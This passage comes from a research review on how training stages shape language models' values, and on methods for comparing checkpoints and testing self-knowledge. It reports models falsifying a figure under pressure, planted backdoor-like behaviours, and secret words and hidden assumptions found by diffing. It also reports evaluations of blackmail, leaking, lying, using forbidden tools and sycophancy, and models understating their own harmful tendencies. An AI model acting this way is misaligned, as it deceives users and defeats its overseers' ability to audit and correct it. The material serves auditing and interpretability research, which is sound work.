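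Training Llama 3B on WildChat raised its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came within the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The difference reflects the datasets' contents, as 72.3% of WildChat's examples on related topics were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Qwen models showed the same contrast.

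Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT largely establishes a model's values, while Itzhak and colleagues trace biases mainly to pretraining. Both can be right about what they measured. An SFT example can directly show a neutral answer for the model to imitate. Anchoring appears only in the difference between answers to two versions of a question, so there may be no single unbiased answer for an example to show. Itzhak and colleagues picked base models with contrasting biases, while Bhatia and colleagues picked datasets with contrasting contents. Each choice tends to enlarge the effect of the factor that the study found most important.

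Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used DPO, PPO (a common algorithm for RLHF) and SimPO, which resembles DPO but doesn't compare the model with its earlier checkpoint. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which is fair for most of their figures but not all. After training on UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 0.27 with SimPO and 0.20 with PPO. Both changes are larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration.

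They suspected that values usually changed little because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in style and took similar stances. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made the supportive answers the chosen ones in one version of the data and the rejected ones in the other. DPO on the first version raised Llama 3B's support on immigration by 0.53, compared with 0.15 for SimPO. On the second version, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

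PPO hardly changed the model's stance with either version. It penalizes the model for moving away from the SFT checkpoint, and weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. So preference training can change a model's values substantially, depending on the contrast between the answers and on the training objective. The same two factors affected how much OLMo 3 learned to give way to users' objections.

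### Moral judgment before and after fine-tuning

Base models already distinguish between kinds of moral concern. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. For each of five concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), they found a direction in each model's activations that separated stories about that concern from other stories. On human-labelled Reddit posts, each direction also separated posts about its concern from the rest in all seven base models, though sometimes weakly.

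Instruction tuning altered this structure differently in each family. It made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but made all five concerns less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Because each developer used its own data, this before-and-after comparison can't show whether the differences came from the base models or the tuning. A model that distinguishes loyalty from care could also put either first when they conflict.

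Base models can do better on moral questions than their direct answers suggest. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used an algorithm that labels a set of moral claims true or false without any human answers. It searches for labels that don't contradict one another and that the base model can easily predict from the rest. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments, Llama 3.1 8B did little better than chance when asked directly, and its chat version scored about 8 percentage points higher. With the algorithm, all four base models in the study scored at least 81%, higher than the chat versions did with ordinary prompts.

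Someone comparing direct answers would therefore attribute to fine-tuning moral knowledge that the base model already had. The source of that knowledge is less clear, because Norm Bank was public before these models existed and their pretraining data may have included some of its answers. A model's high agreement with common opinion is also weak evidence about its judgment on disputed questions, such as whether anyone can wrong the dead.

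### One base model, two recipes

Fine-tuning may affect whether a model acts on its moral judgments, even if pretraining supplies much of the knowledge behind them. For *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 248 scenarios with the help of language models. In one, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. If the figure is below 30, the hospital will receive a bonus and Dana will keep her job. The model judges what Dana should do in one conversation, then plays Dana and chooses an action in a separate one. OLMo 3 7B judged that she should report the true figure, but as Dana it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

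Models may choose differently in the two roles even when nothing is at stake, so each scenario has a version without the pressure. The measure of interest is

$$E = (p_{\text{act}} - p_{\text{judge}})_{\text{pressure}} - (p_{\text{act}} - p_{\text{judge}})_{\text{no pressure}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrongful option. If a model gives it 0.44 when acting and 0.26 when judging, and 0.28 and 0.16 without the pressure, then $E$ is 0.06. These are the results for five models on a wider set of 586 scenarios:

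| Model | Base model | Fine-tuned by | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 | Meta | 0.028 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 | Allen Institute for AI | 0.001 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | OLMo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | −0.008 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, without reasoning | Not public | OpenAI | −0.001 |

The intervals for Meta's model and OLMo 3 exclude zero, and those for the other three include it. The first two rows are the most informative because both models started from the same weights, so pretraining can't account for the difference between them. Tülu 3 showed no gap even after SFT, so the two recipes must have diverged early. In OLMo 3, the gap was already present after SFT, and DPO didn't enlarge it.

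The effects are small compared with the effect of an instruction. Telling the models to take the wrongful option raised its probability by 0.50 to 0.62 relative to their own judgment. The comparison can't show whether Meta's recipe created the gap or the Allen Institute's removed it, because Reblitz-Richardson could test the base model only by having it complete plain text, a format that gave misleading results for chat models. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the data from that of the rest of each recipe, or from chance, since each developer released one final model.

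This is only one row of a crossed design. The missing row would apply both recipes to another base model. OLMo 3, which has the same developers as Tülu 3, can't supply that row because both its base model and its fine-tuning are different.

### A base model is more than its corpus

Even a complete crossed design can explain only the differences between the models in the table, not what they have in common. Suppose both base models in the invented example had been trained on plenty of Epicurean philosophy, and all four fine-tuned models gave "sound" log-odds of 2.0. Changing the base model would have no effect, even though pretraining could fully explain the result. Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen were all trained on large amounts of web text, so swapping base models may be least likely to reveal the errors they share.

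When swapping the base model changes a bias or value, the swap doesn't identify the text responsible. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in their corpora, and any of these differences could have produced their opposite belief biases. Llama's and Gemma's pretraining corpora aren't public, so researchers can't search them for whatever made one favour freedom and the other love. Most of these experiments also used models with at most 11 billion parameters. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with size in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that other biases also grow with size.

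To isolate the effect of the pretraining corpus, researchers would have to pretrain the same architecture on two corpora, then fine-tune both models on identical data. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but judged it too expensive. Researchers could instead pretrain a small model many times, removing one kind of text each time, as they have already done to study how models learn grammar and simple facts. But a model that small may not be able to judge an argument about the dead.

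## Comparing the internals of two checkpoints

Benchmarks and paired prompts can reveal only the changes that somebody thought to test for. If a developer asks two checkpoints about the dead promisee, once with a proud user and once with a neutral one, she will learn whether training changed the effect of the user's pride. But if preference training had also taught the model to approve of any argument with numbered premises, she would notice only if she happened to vary the numbering.

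Model diffing can help a researcher find a change she didn't suspect. She compares the checkpoints' activations, or the scores they give to possible next words, on ordinary text. This gives her a list of words or features from which to form a hypothesis. Most of these methods don't need the training data, so an outsider with the base and final versions of an open-weight model can use them too.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

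Fine-tuning on one narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on text about something else. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) used this shift to infer what the fine-tuning was about. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 pieces of web text and recorded the middle layer's activations $\mathbf{h}$ on the first five tokens. For each position $j$, they averaged the difference over the $N$ texts:

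$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i) - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\right].$$

Averaging the differences removes whatever varies from text to text. Suppose activations had two dimensions and the differences on three texts were $(1.0, 0.6)$, $(1.1, -0.5)$ and $(0.9, -0.1)$. Their average is $(1.0, 0)$, the shift that all three texts share.

A technique called Patchscope turns this vector into words. It inserts the vector into the model's activations at the end of a prompt in which each word appears twice in a row, so that the model continues with the words that the vector most resembles. The researchers also added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday prompts. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope gave words such as "stocks" and "investments". With the vector added, the same model responded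 to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by pitching high-growth stocks.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Six had trained on harmful advice and become harmful on other subjects too, six were hiding a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a love of cats. An agent built on GPT-5 tried to describe what each model had learned, and another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model:

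| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is a low standard. For the models with false facts, the agent could earn it by naming the topic, such as baking cakes, without finding any of the false claims. The method is therefore much better at showing which topic to investigate than at showing what the model now believes.

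The shift seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the same part of the original model's activations. All three models then became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

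Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the shift. When the two kinds of text were equally common, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. The models also learned the false facts less firmly, though the drop was large in only one of them.

A change in judgment may be even harder to find this way. If training made a model approve of arguments only when the user is proud of them, the first five tokens of a web page would probably not trigger that change, so the average difference could be close to zero.

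### Words whose scores rose most

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' *logits* instead, which are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. Their method works as follows:

1. Run both models on about 1,000 ordinary texts, stopping after the first 30 tokens of each.
2. At every position, subtract the original model's logit for each token from the fine-tuned model's, and list the 100 tokens that rose most.
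3. Count how often each token appears across the 30,000 lists, and keep the most frequent ones.

Comparing the two checkpoints' next-token probabilities can reveal changes that sampled answers would almost never show. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in a billion to one in a million in the middle of a football report, nobody reading the model's answers would notice, but "cake" could still be near the top of a list of tokens ranked by relative increase in probability. The method needs no access to activations, but both models must divide text into the same tokens.

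Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with activation differences on models whose fine-tuning data was mixed with varying amounts of ordinary text. At every ratio, from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, Diff Mining found more relevant words and helped an agent write better descriptions.

They also tried a harder case, an open copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The top words related to at least a third of the 52 invented reward-model errors. "Chocolate" matched the supposed preference for recipes with chocolate, and "Kotlin" matched an error about that programming language. Several forms of "AI" were at or near the top, which fits the theme that all 52 errors share.

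These matches are easier to see for someone who already knows the answers. For example, the researchers linked the word "math" to a supposed preference for reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. An auditor who saw only "math" would know which subject to ask about, but would still have to discover what was odd about the model's responses. Other researchers have tried to avoid this guesswork by training adapters that make a model describe its own changes.

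The choice of text also affects what the comparison finds. With Spanish or multilingual text, it found words for colours, because one of the errors concerned colour words in Spanish answers. With mathematics problems, it found an error about writing probabilities as odds. An investigator looking for changes in judgment could therefore replace the web pages with a few hundred arguments that stop just before the verdict. If "sound" and "compelling" then rose on most of them, it would be worth testing whether the later checkpoint approves of arguments more readily.

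Some of the words reflect only the form of the training data. Kocher and colleagues grouped words that tended to rise together in a model that had learned false facts about cakes and computer code. One group was about baking and another about code, but a third consisted almost entirely of all-caps fragments from the headings of the invented documents.

### A shared dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It represents both models' activations on a text with one set of features, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model:

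$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}.$$

Here $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ on the text, the vectors $\mathbf{d}_j$ are its directions, and the vectors $\mathbf{b}$ are constants. If $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ is zero, the feature does not contribute to reconstructing the base model's activations. Researchers took such features to be exclusive to the chat model, and therefore introduced by fine-tuning.

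Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that many of these features exist in the base model as well. The original crosscoder keeps the number of active features low by adding a penalty to its loss:

$$\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

The penalty can create false exclusive features in two ways, the first of which is by shrinking a weak direction to zero. In a simplified example with $f_j = 1$, suppose a feature contributes 0.3 to the base model's activations and 1.0 to the chat model's. Training sets the length $d$ of each model's direction to minimize $(a-d)^2 + \lambda d$, where $a$ is the true contribution and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The best length is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the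 length is 0.7 for the chat model and zero for the base model, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model even though it contributes 30% as much in the base model.

The other way is to split a shared feature in two. If the feature's directions in the base and chat models have lengths 3 and 4, the penalty per unit of strength is 7 whether the crosscoder learns one shared feature or a separate one for each model, so the penalty doesn't discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

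*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes another experiment, in which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues penalized the joint length of the two directions instead. The crosscoder then produced no exclusive features. In the example above, the joint length is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so one shared feature gets a smaller penalty than two separate ones. Because the number of exclusive features depends on the penalty, it can't be used to measure how much fine-tuning changed the model.

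Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. To check individual features, they found the multiple of each chat-model feature that best explained the base model's activations and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. Shrinking or splitting affected most of the 3,176 features that had looked exclusive to the chat model under the original penalty.

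They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a direction, so it doesn't push weak ones to zero. This crosscoder found fewer features that appeared exclusive to one checkpoint, but more that actually were. Some of these responded to false information, some to personal questions, and several to different reasons for refusing a request.

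### Looking for small changes

BatchTopK is less suited to narrow fine-tuning, which may alter only a few weak features. Those features do little to reduce the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder tends to use its limited number of active features on what the models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss for the difference $\Delta$ between the two models' activations:

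$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \Delta - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta \right\rVert^2.$$

The matrices $W$ contain each model's feature directions. The vector $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of a reserved 80% of the features, and only these can explain the difference. The researchers also had each model answer ordinary prompts and then ran both models on the answers, so that the text reflected what fine-tuning had changed.

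They tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters, covering false facts, harmful advice, a secret word and a love of cats. For each model, they examined the three features most specific to it. They counted a success if steering with a feature and reading the examples that activated it most strongly both pointed to the planted behaviour. The new method succeeded on all ten models, an older design with reserved shared features on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on only four or five. When given two identical copies of a Llama model, the new crosscoder correctly found no exclusive features.

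By default, the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data, which an outsider often wouldn't have. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. On most tasks, the new method gave an automated grader about as much information as activation differences did, but it gave less about the love of cats.

A feature specific to the fine-tuned model may reflect something the base model could already do. Adding the direction for harmful advice to the base model's activations made it give harmful advice too. Fine-tuning may therefore have activated an existing tendency instead of creating one, which is the same ambiguity that crossed designs are meant to resolve.

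### Asking a language model to compare the answers

Looking inside two models takes more work than reading their answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that use only the answers. In one, a language model listed how two models' answers differed on each of 1,000 real user prompts, then grouped and summarized the differences. In the other, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder read the answers, and the researchers looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers. Both methods produced hypotheses such as "Model A uses more tables", which a language-model judge checked on 500 new prompts.

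The two methods performed about equally well, though the language model's descriptions were more abstract. On a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, both found the harmful advice. The hypothesis that the model gives harmful advice identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts. The language-model method also found that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

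Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is female. They instead detected shorter, less detailed answers and occasional repetition, and the language-model method also detected more factual errors. These were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues investigated the failure and found that the model had never stated its assumption in response to these prompts, few of which gave it any reason to.

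The researchers suggest that a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they ran the sparse autoencoder on the answers, not on the Gemma model's activations. So "competitive" in the title doesn't mean that analyzing answers works as well as activation differences or crosscoders.

They also compared two versions of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer preview used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. An investigator looking for changes in judgment could easily get a list of formatting changes like these, because they appear on all sorts of prompts, while a new leniency towards bad arguments appears only when somebody submits one. Using only prompts that ask for a verdict would help, but the investigator would have to suspect in advance that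 verdicts had changed.

### Exchanging early and late layers

A diff may locate a change in a particular layer without showing how it affects the model's behaviour. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) tests whether a change in the late layers has its effect without the changes in the early layers. He has a base model and its fine-tuned descendant continue the same prompt until their next-token predictions differ. He then runs each model's early layers with each model's late layers, giving four combinations, and measures $Y$, the logit of the descendant's preferred token minus the logit of the base model's.

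Replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's changes $Y$ by $\Delta_B$ when the early layers come from the base model, and by $\Delta_D$ when they come from the descendant. The difference,

$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B,$$

shows how much more effective the new late layers are with their own early layers. It is the same kind of interaction that appears in a two-by-two design when a dataset has its effect only on one base model.

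| Models | $\Delta_B$ | $\Delta_D$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, and its late layers work just as well on top of the original model's early layers as on its own. In the five instruction-tuned models, which have 4 to 32 billion parameters, the late layers have less than a third of their effect without the early layers they were trained with. A researcher who found a new feature in the late layers of one of these five models could correctly identify where the change was visible but miss most of what it depended on.

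Zhou also fine-tuned pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats. One model in each pair received ordinary instructions, such as a request for JSON, and the other received made-up codes. Both followed their instructions at least 99.8% of the time. $C$ was higher with the codes in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 for Qwen3 4B and 4.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. Two models can therefore learn the same answers but compute them differently across their layers.

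The hybrids are artificial, and $Y$ concerns only one token at a time, but the test could still help explain a verdict. If the DPO checkpoint's late layers favoured "sound" even when they followed the SFT checkpoint's early layers, the change in the late layers would be enough to make that word more likely. If they favoured it only when they followed their own early layers, the investigator would also have to find out how the early layers' processing of the argument or the user's pride had changed.

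### Narrow fine-tunes and full post-training

Most of these success rates come from models with one planted disposition, and that kind of training leaves unusually clear traces. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found minimal traces or none when they applied activation differences to ordinary chat tuning. They also compared two base models with chat models that had then learned false facts. Although this comparison included all of the chat tuning, the agent identified the false facts about as well as when it compared the chat models before and after learning them. Later training on one narrow subject can apparently obscure the traces of the training that turned the model into an assistant.

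The success rates are also hard to compare with one another because the tests measured different things. A method called Watch the Weights subtracts one model's weights from the other's and looks for the directions that fine-tuning changed most. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the method's developers measured how often it caught prompts that trigger a hidden behaviour, while the tests of activation differences graded a description of the whole model.

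Some evidence comes from full post-training. The BatchTopK crosscoder found interpretable features that distinguish Gemma's chat model from its base model, and Zhou's layer swaps gave consistent results across five model families. The crosscoder's feature for false information is perhaps the closest to a judgment. But neither experiment traced a change in a model's verdicts on contested questions, so it is unclear how well diffing would work on a verdict about an argument concerning the dead.

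### From a difference to its cause

Even an accurate diff of what a model learned doesn't identify the training data responsible. The clearest example is the model that loved cats, which was trained on number sequences. Activation differences correctly brought up the word "cat", but a search of the training data for cats would have found nothing.

Comparing checkpoints could similarly mislead an investigator about the cause of sycophancy. Blank and colleagues' models learned to give way to objections because of which models had written the preference data, and almost none of the pairs contained an objection. A crosscoder might find a feature for giving way and lead the investigator to search for pairs that reward it. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because both contributed to the same final weights.

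*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a method that can help separate features that changed because the text was different from features that changed because the model was. Researchers start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and continue training it in three steps, using the base model's activations on the fine-tuning data, then the fine-tuned model's activations on the original data, and finally the fine-tuned model's activations on the fine-tuning data. They then compare how the features change at each step. The method could link a feature to the fine-tuning stage, but that stage may contain hundreds of thousands of examples.

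A developer who has the training data can use a diff to choose what to test. Suppose the words that rose most between the SFT and DPO checkpoints were words of praise. She could rank the preference pairs by how well they match that change, then repeat DPO without the top-ranked pairs, as Xiao and Aranguri did for harmful compliance.

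## Asking a model why it judges as it does

Corpus counts, influence functions and model diffing all require something an ordinary user doesn't have, such as the training data or the weights, but she can still ask the model. Suppose it has said that her argument about promises to the dead is sound, and she asks why. It might reply that the premises seem plausible, or that its training made it too encouraging. Either reply takes one query to get and sounds reasonable. To decide how far to trust it, she needs to know what the model is reporting and how it could have got that information.

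### A tendency, a prompt cause or a training cause

The model might report a *tendency*, such as how often it approves of arguments whose authors are proud of them. It might name a *prompt cause*, such as the user's pride in the argument. Or it might name a *training cause*, such as the preference data that made it easy to sway.

An experimenter can check a reported tendency by giving the model many arguments to judge. To check a reported cause in the prompt, the experimenter can remove that part of the prompt and ask again. Checking a reported training cause requires a second model with different training. The model giving the report has never been that second model and can't run it.

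The model's weights don't help much either, because they reflect the combined effect of training without recording which stage caused which change. Suppose SFT raised one weight by 0.20 and preference training then lowered it by 0.05. The weight would end up 0.15 higher, just as it would if SFT had added 0.05 and preference training 0.10. Billions of weights together hold more information than one, but researchers looking for traces of a training stage usually subtract an earlier checkpoint, which the model doesn't have during a conversation.

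A model can remember a document without having any record of how the document affected its judgments. For example, it may be able to recite Epicurus on death, but that doesn't show whether Epicurus or a preference for encouraging answers led it to call an argument sound.

Training also does little to teach a model about itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. They also suggest that a tendency is harder to report than a single answer. The computation that produces an answer represents properties of that answer, but no single computation represents how often the model would give way across a thousand conversations.

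### Where a correct answer could come from

A model could still name the right training cause by drawing on published accounts of how developers train chat models. Its pretraining text probably includes papers about human raters' preference for agreement, so it can attribute a flattering verdict to preference training and may well be right. But it would give the same explanation even if its own preference data had not favored agreement. Similarly, Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model because training taught it to, without examining its own architecture.

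Published accounts can be wrong, too. Many researchers assumed that preference training creates sycophancy, until they compared checkpoints and found that much of it was present before that stage. A model that learned from their earlier papers would probably repeat the assumption.

The model could also infer a cause from its own outputs. If it rereads its reply and sees that it praised the argument before mentioning any premise, it can infer that it was trying to please. Anyone else with the transcript could make the same inference.

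Finally, the model might read its internal states. Its activations might contain information that the text doesn't, such as how close it came to answering "unsound". Only this route would count as privileged access. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, count a report as introspective only if it depends on information in the model's internal states that the input alone doesn't provide. If a classifier that sees only the input predicts the answer equally well, the report isn't evidence of introspection.

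A model without privileged access to the training causes of its judgments can still give a true and useful answer, but the user has no reason to ask that model rather than another.

### Predicting its own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know their own tendencies by having them predict their behaviour. They used nine evaluations, which measured:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
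- use of a forbidden tool under pressure
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving up a correct answer when the user insists on a different one
- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer
- handing that customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking and letting someone die when the model's goals are under threat

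The study covered twelve model entries from six companies. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, and the model's rate is the share of its correct answers that it abandons. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its rate in every condition, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. They used one part of the data to choose the wording of the questions and another part to test it.

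A correlation measures how well a model's predictions track where it is more likely to misbehave, and ignores whether they are too high or too low overall. Suppose a model gives way on 50%, 60% and 70% of questions in three subjects and predicts 10%, 20% and 30%. The correlation is a perfect 1, though every prediction is 40 points too low. A model that predicts 0% for every subject gets a score of zero because its predictions don't rank the subjects.

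A positive correlation wouldn't show that a model knows anything about itself, since most models may misbehave in the same places. The researchers therefore put the same question to each model about "capable AI agents in general". They also predicted each model's behaviour from the average of what the *other* models said about themselves. These are the average correlations:

| What the models received | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
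|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The models could barely predict their own behaviour from a description alone. Seeing the exact items helped, but it helped about as much when the question was about AI agents in general rather than about the model itself. The difference between the two results (+0.24 and +0.28) is small enough to be chance.

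The +0.35 probably exaggerates how much better other models are, because it comes from averaging several models' predictions, which cancels some of the noise in each one. Comparing single models avoids this problem, and with the exact items, a model's predictions correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with another model's. If the predictions contained much self-knowledge, they should have matched the model's own behaviour far better than another model's.

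The researchers also showed each model its measured rates in other conditions. This raised the correlation to +0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached +0.28 with the same rates. The useful information was in the rates, and the models had no advantage over an outside analyst in interpreting them.

### How much was there to know?

A model can't show self-knowledge on an evaluation where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation in behaviour was specific to each model:

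$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation possible given measurement noise. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, the share is 56%.

The share was only about 4% for accuracy on exam questions, because the models mostly found the same subjects hard, so we can learn little from poor self-prediction there. It was about 97% for breaking the airline's rules, so there was plenty to know, yet predictions from the exact items reached only +0.11. That figure is rough because it rests on seven tasks per model. The models also saw only the start of each task, not the long conversation that followed.

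The predictions showed a faint sign of something specific to the model. After the researchers accounted for how other models behaved, predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with the model's own behaviour, and +0.21 in the sycophancy evaluation. This might be self-knowledge, or it might be a general skill at reading the items, which the other models' average behaviour didn't capture.

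Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On four evaluations that could be used with both frontier and smaller models, the correlation between predictions from a description and actual behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models. The interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Reasoning improved two of the three frontier models' predictions about themselves, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general.

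### A model that predicts it will never give way

Llama 3.3 70B predicted its own sycophancy poorly. Given a description of the sycophancy evaluation, it predicted that it would abandon 0% of its correct answers in every subject, but it abandoned some, and more in some subjects than in others. When it was given the exact questions, its predictions had a correlation of +0.20 with its actual behavior. The average rates of the other models, which don't require asking Llama anything, had a correlation of +0.37.

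In Blandfort and Pawar's example, Llama also predicted 0% for a capable AI assistant in general, so the denial wasn't only about itself. Across models, though, predictions showed a clear bias in the models' own favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory, but they had predicted in advance that models would understate harmful behaviour.

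To test whether the models knew how they would behave but hid it, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a survey technique that lets people admit to something without saying so directly. The model sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many of them it would engage in. Comparing its counts with and without the sensitive behaviour on the list gives an estimate of how often it would engage in that behaviour. In the six smaller models, these estimates had zero correlation with actual behaviour. That makes hidden self-knowledge less likely, though Blandfort and Pawar say their tests can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

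"I wouldn't call an argument sound just to please you" is therefore weak reassurance for the user with the argument about the dead. She would learn at least as much by asking how often AI assistants in general call arguments sound to please users, and the answer would probably be less flattering to the assistant.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people asked why they did something often have no access to the process that produced the behaviour, so they answer from a general theory of what would plausibly cause it. Such answers can be correct, but an observer who shares the theory would give the same ones. Blandfort and Pawar's results fit this account closely, with a theory of AI assistants in place of a theory of people. The comparison doesn't show whether the underlying processes are alike, but it suggests that asking someone else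 the same question would be a control for both people and models.

### Naming a cause in the prompt

A cause in the prompt should be easier for a model to report than a cause in its training, because the prompt is part of the model's input. *Did the Model Use That?* tests this with factual questions in which the user suggests an answer. The model ends its reply with a line naming any information it relied on.

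To label whether each suggestion had mattered, the researchers sampled four answers from the model without it. They counted the suggestion as mattering if the model had followed it but gave the suggested answer at most once in the four samples. They counted it as not mattering if the model hadn't followed it, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the samples anyway. They left out cases where the model had followed the suggestion and gave the same answer in exactly two samples.

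They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on suggestions that changed its answer and on those that didn't. A model that always or never credits the user scores 50%. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the suggestions that had changed its answer, but also 65% of those that hadn't, so its balanced accuracy was (71 + 35)/2, or 53%. Nine of the eleven frontier models made the opposite error, crediting only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. The best of the eleven scored 66%.

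The researchers then fine-tuned open models on their own replies, correcting only the final line. These are the balanced accuracies before and after training, in percent:

| Model | All answers | Only answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 49 → 86 | 49 → 77 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 → 90 | 68 → 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 60 → 87 | 64 → 74 |

The right-hand column is more informative. A rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches her suggestion scores 76% to 89% on all answers, even though it uses no information about the model, because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer on their own. Among answers that agree with the user, the same rule scores 50%. The trained models scored higher, so they had learned something about when they would have given the same answer without the suggestion.

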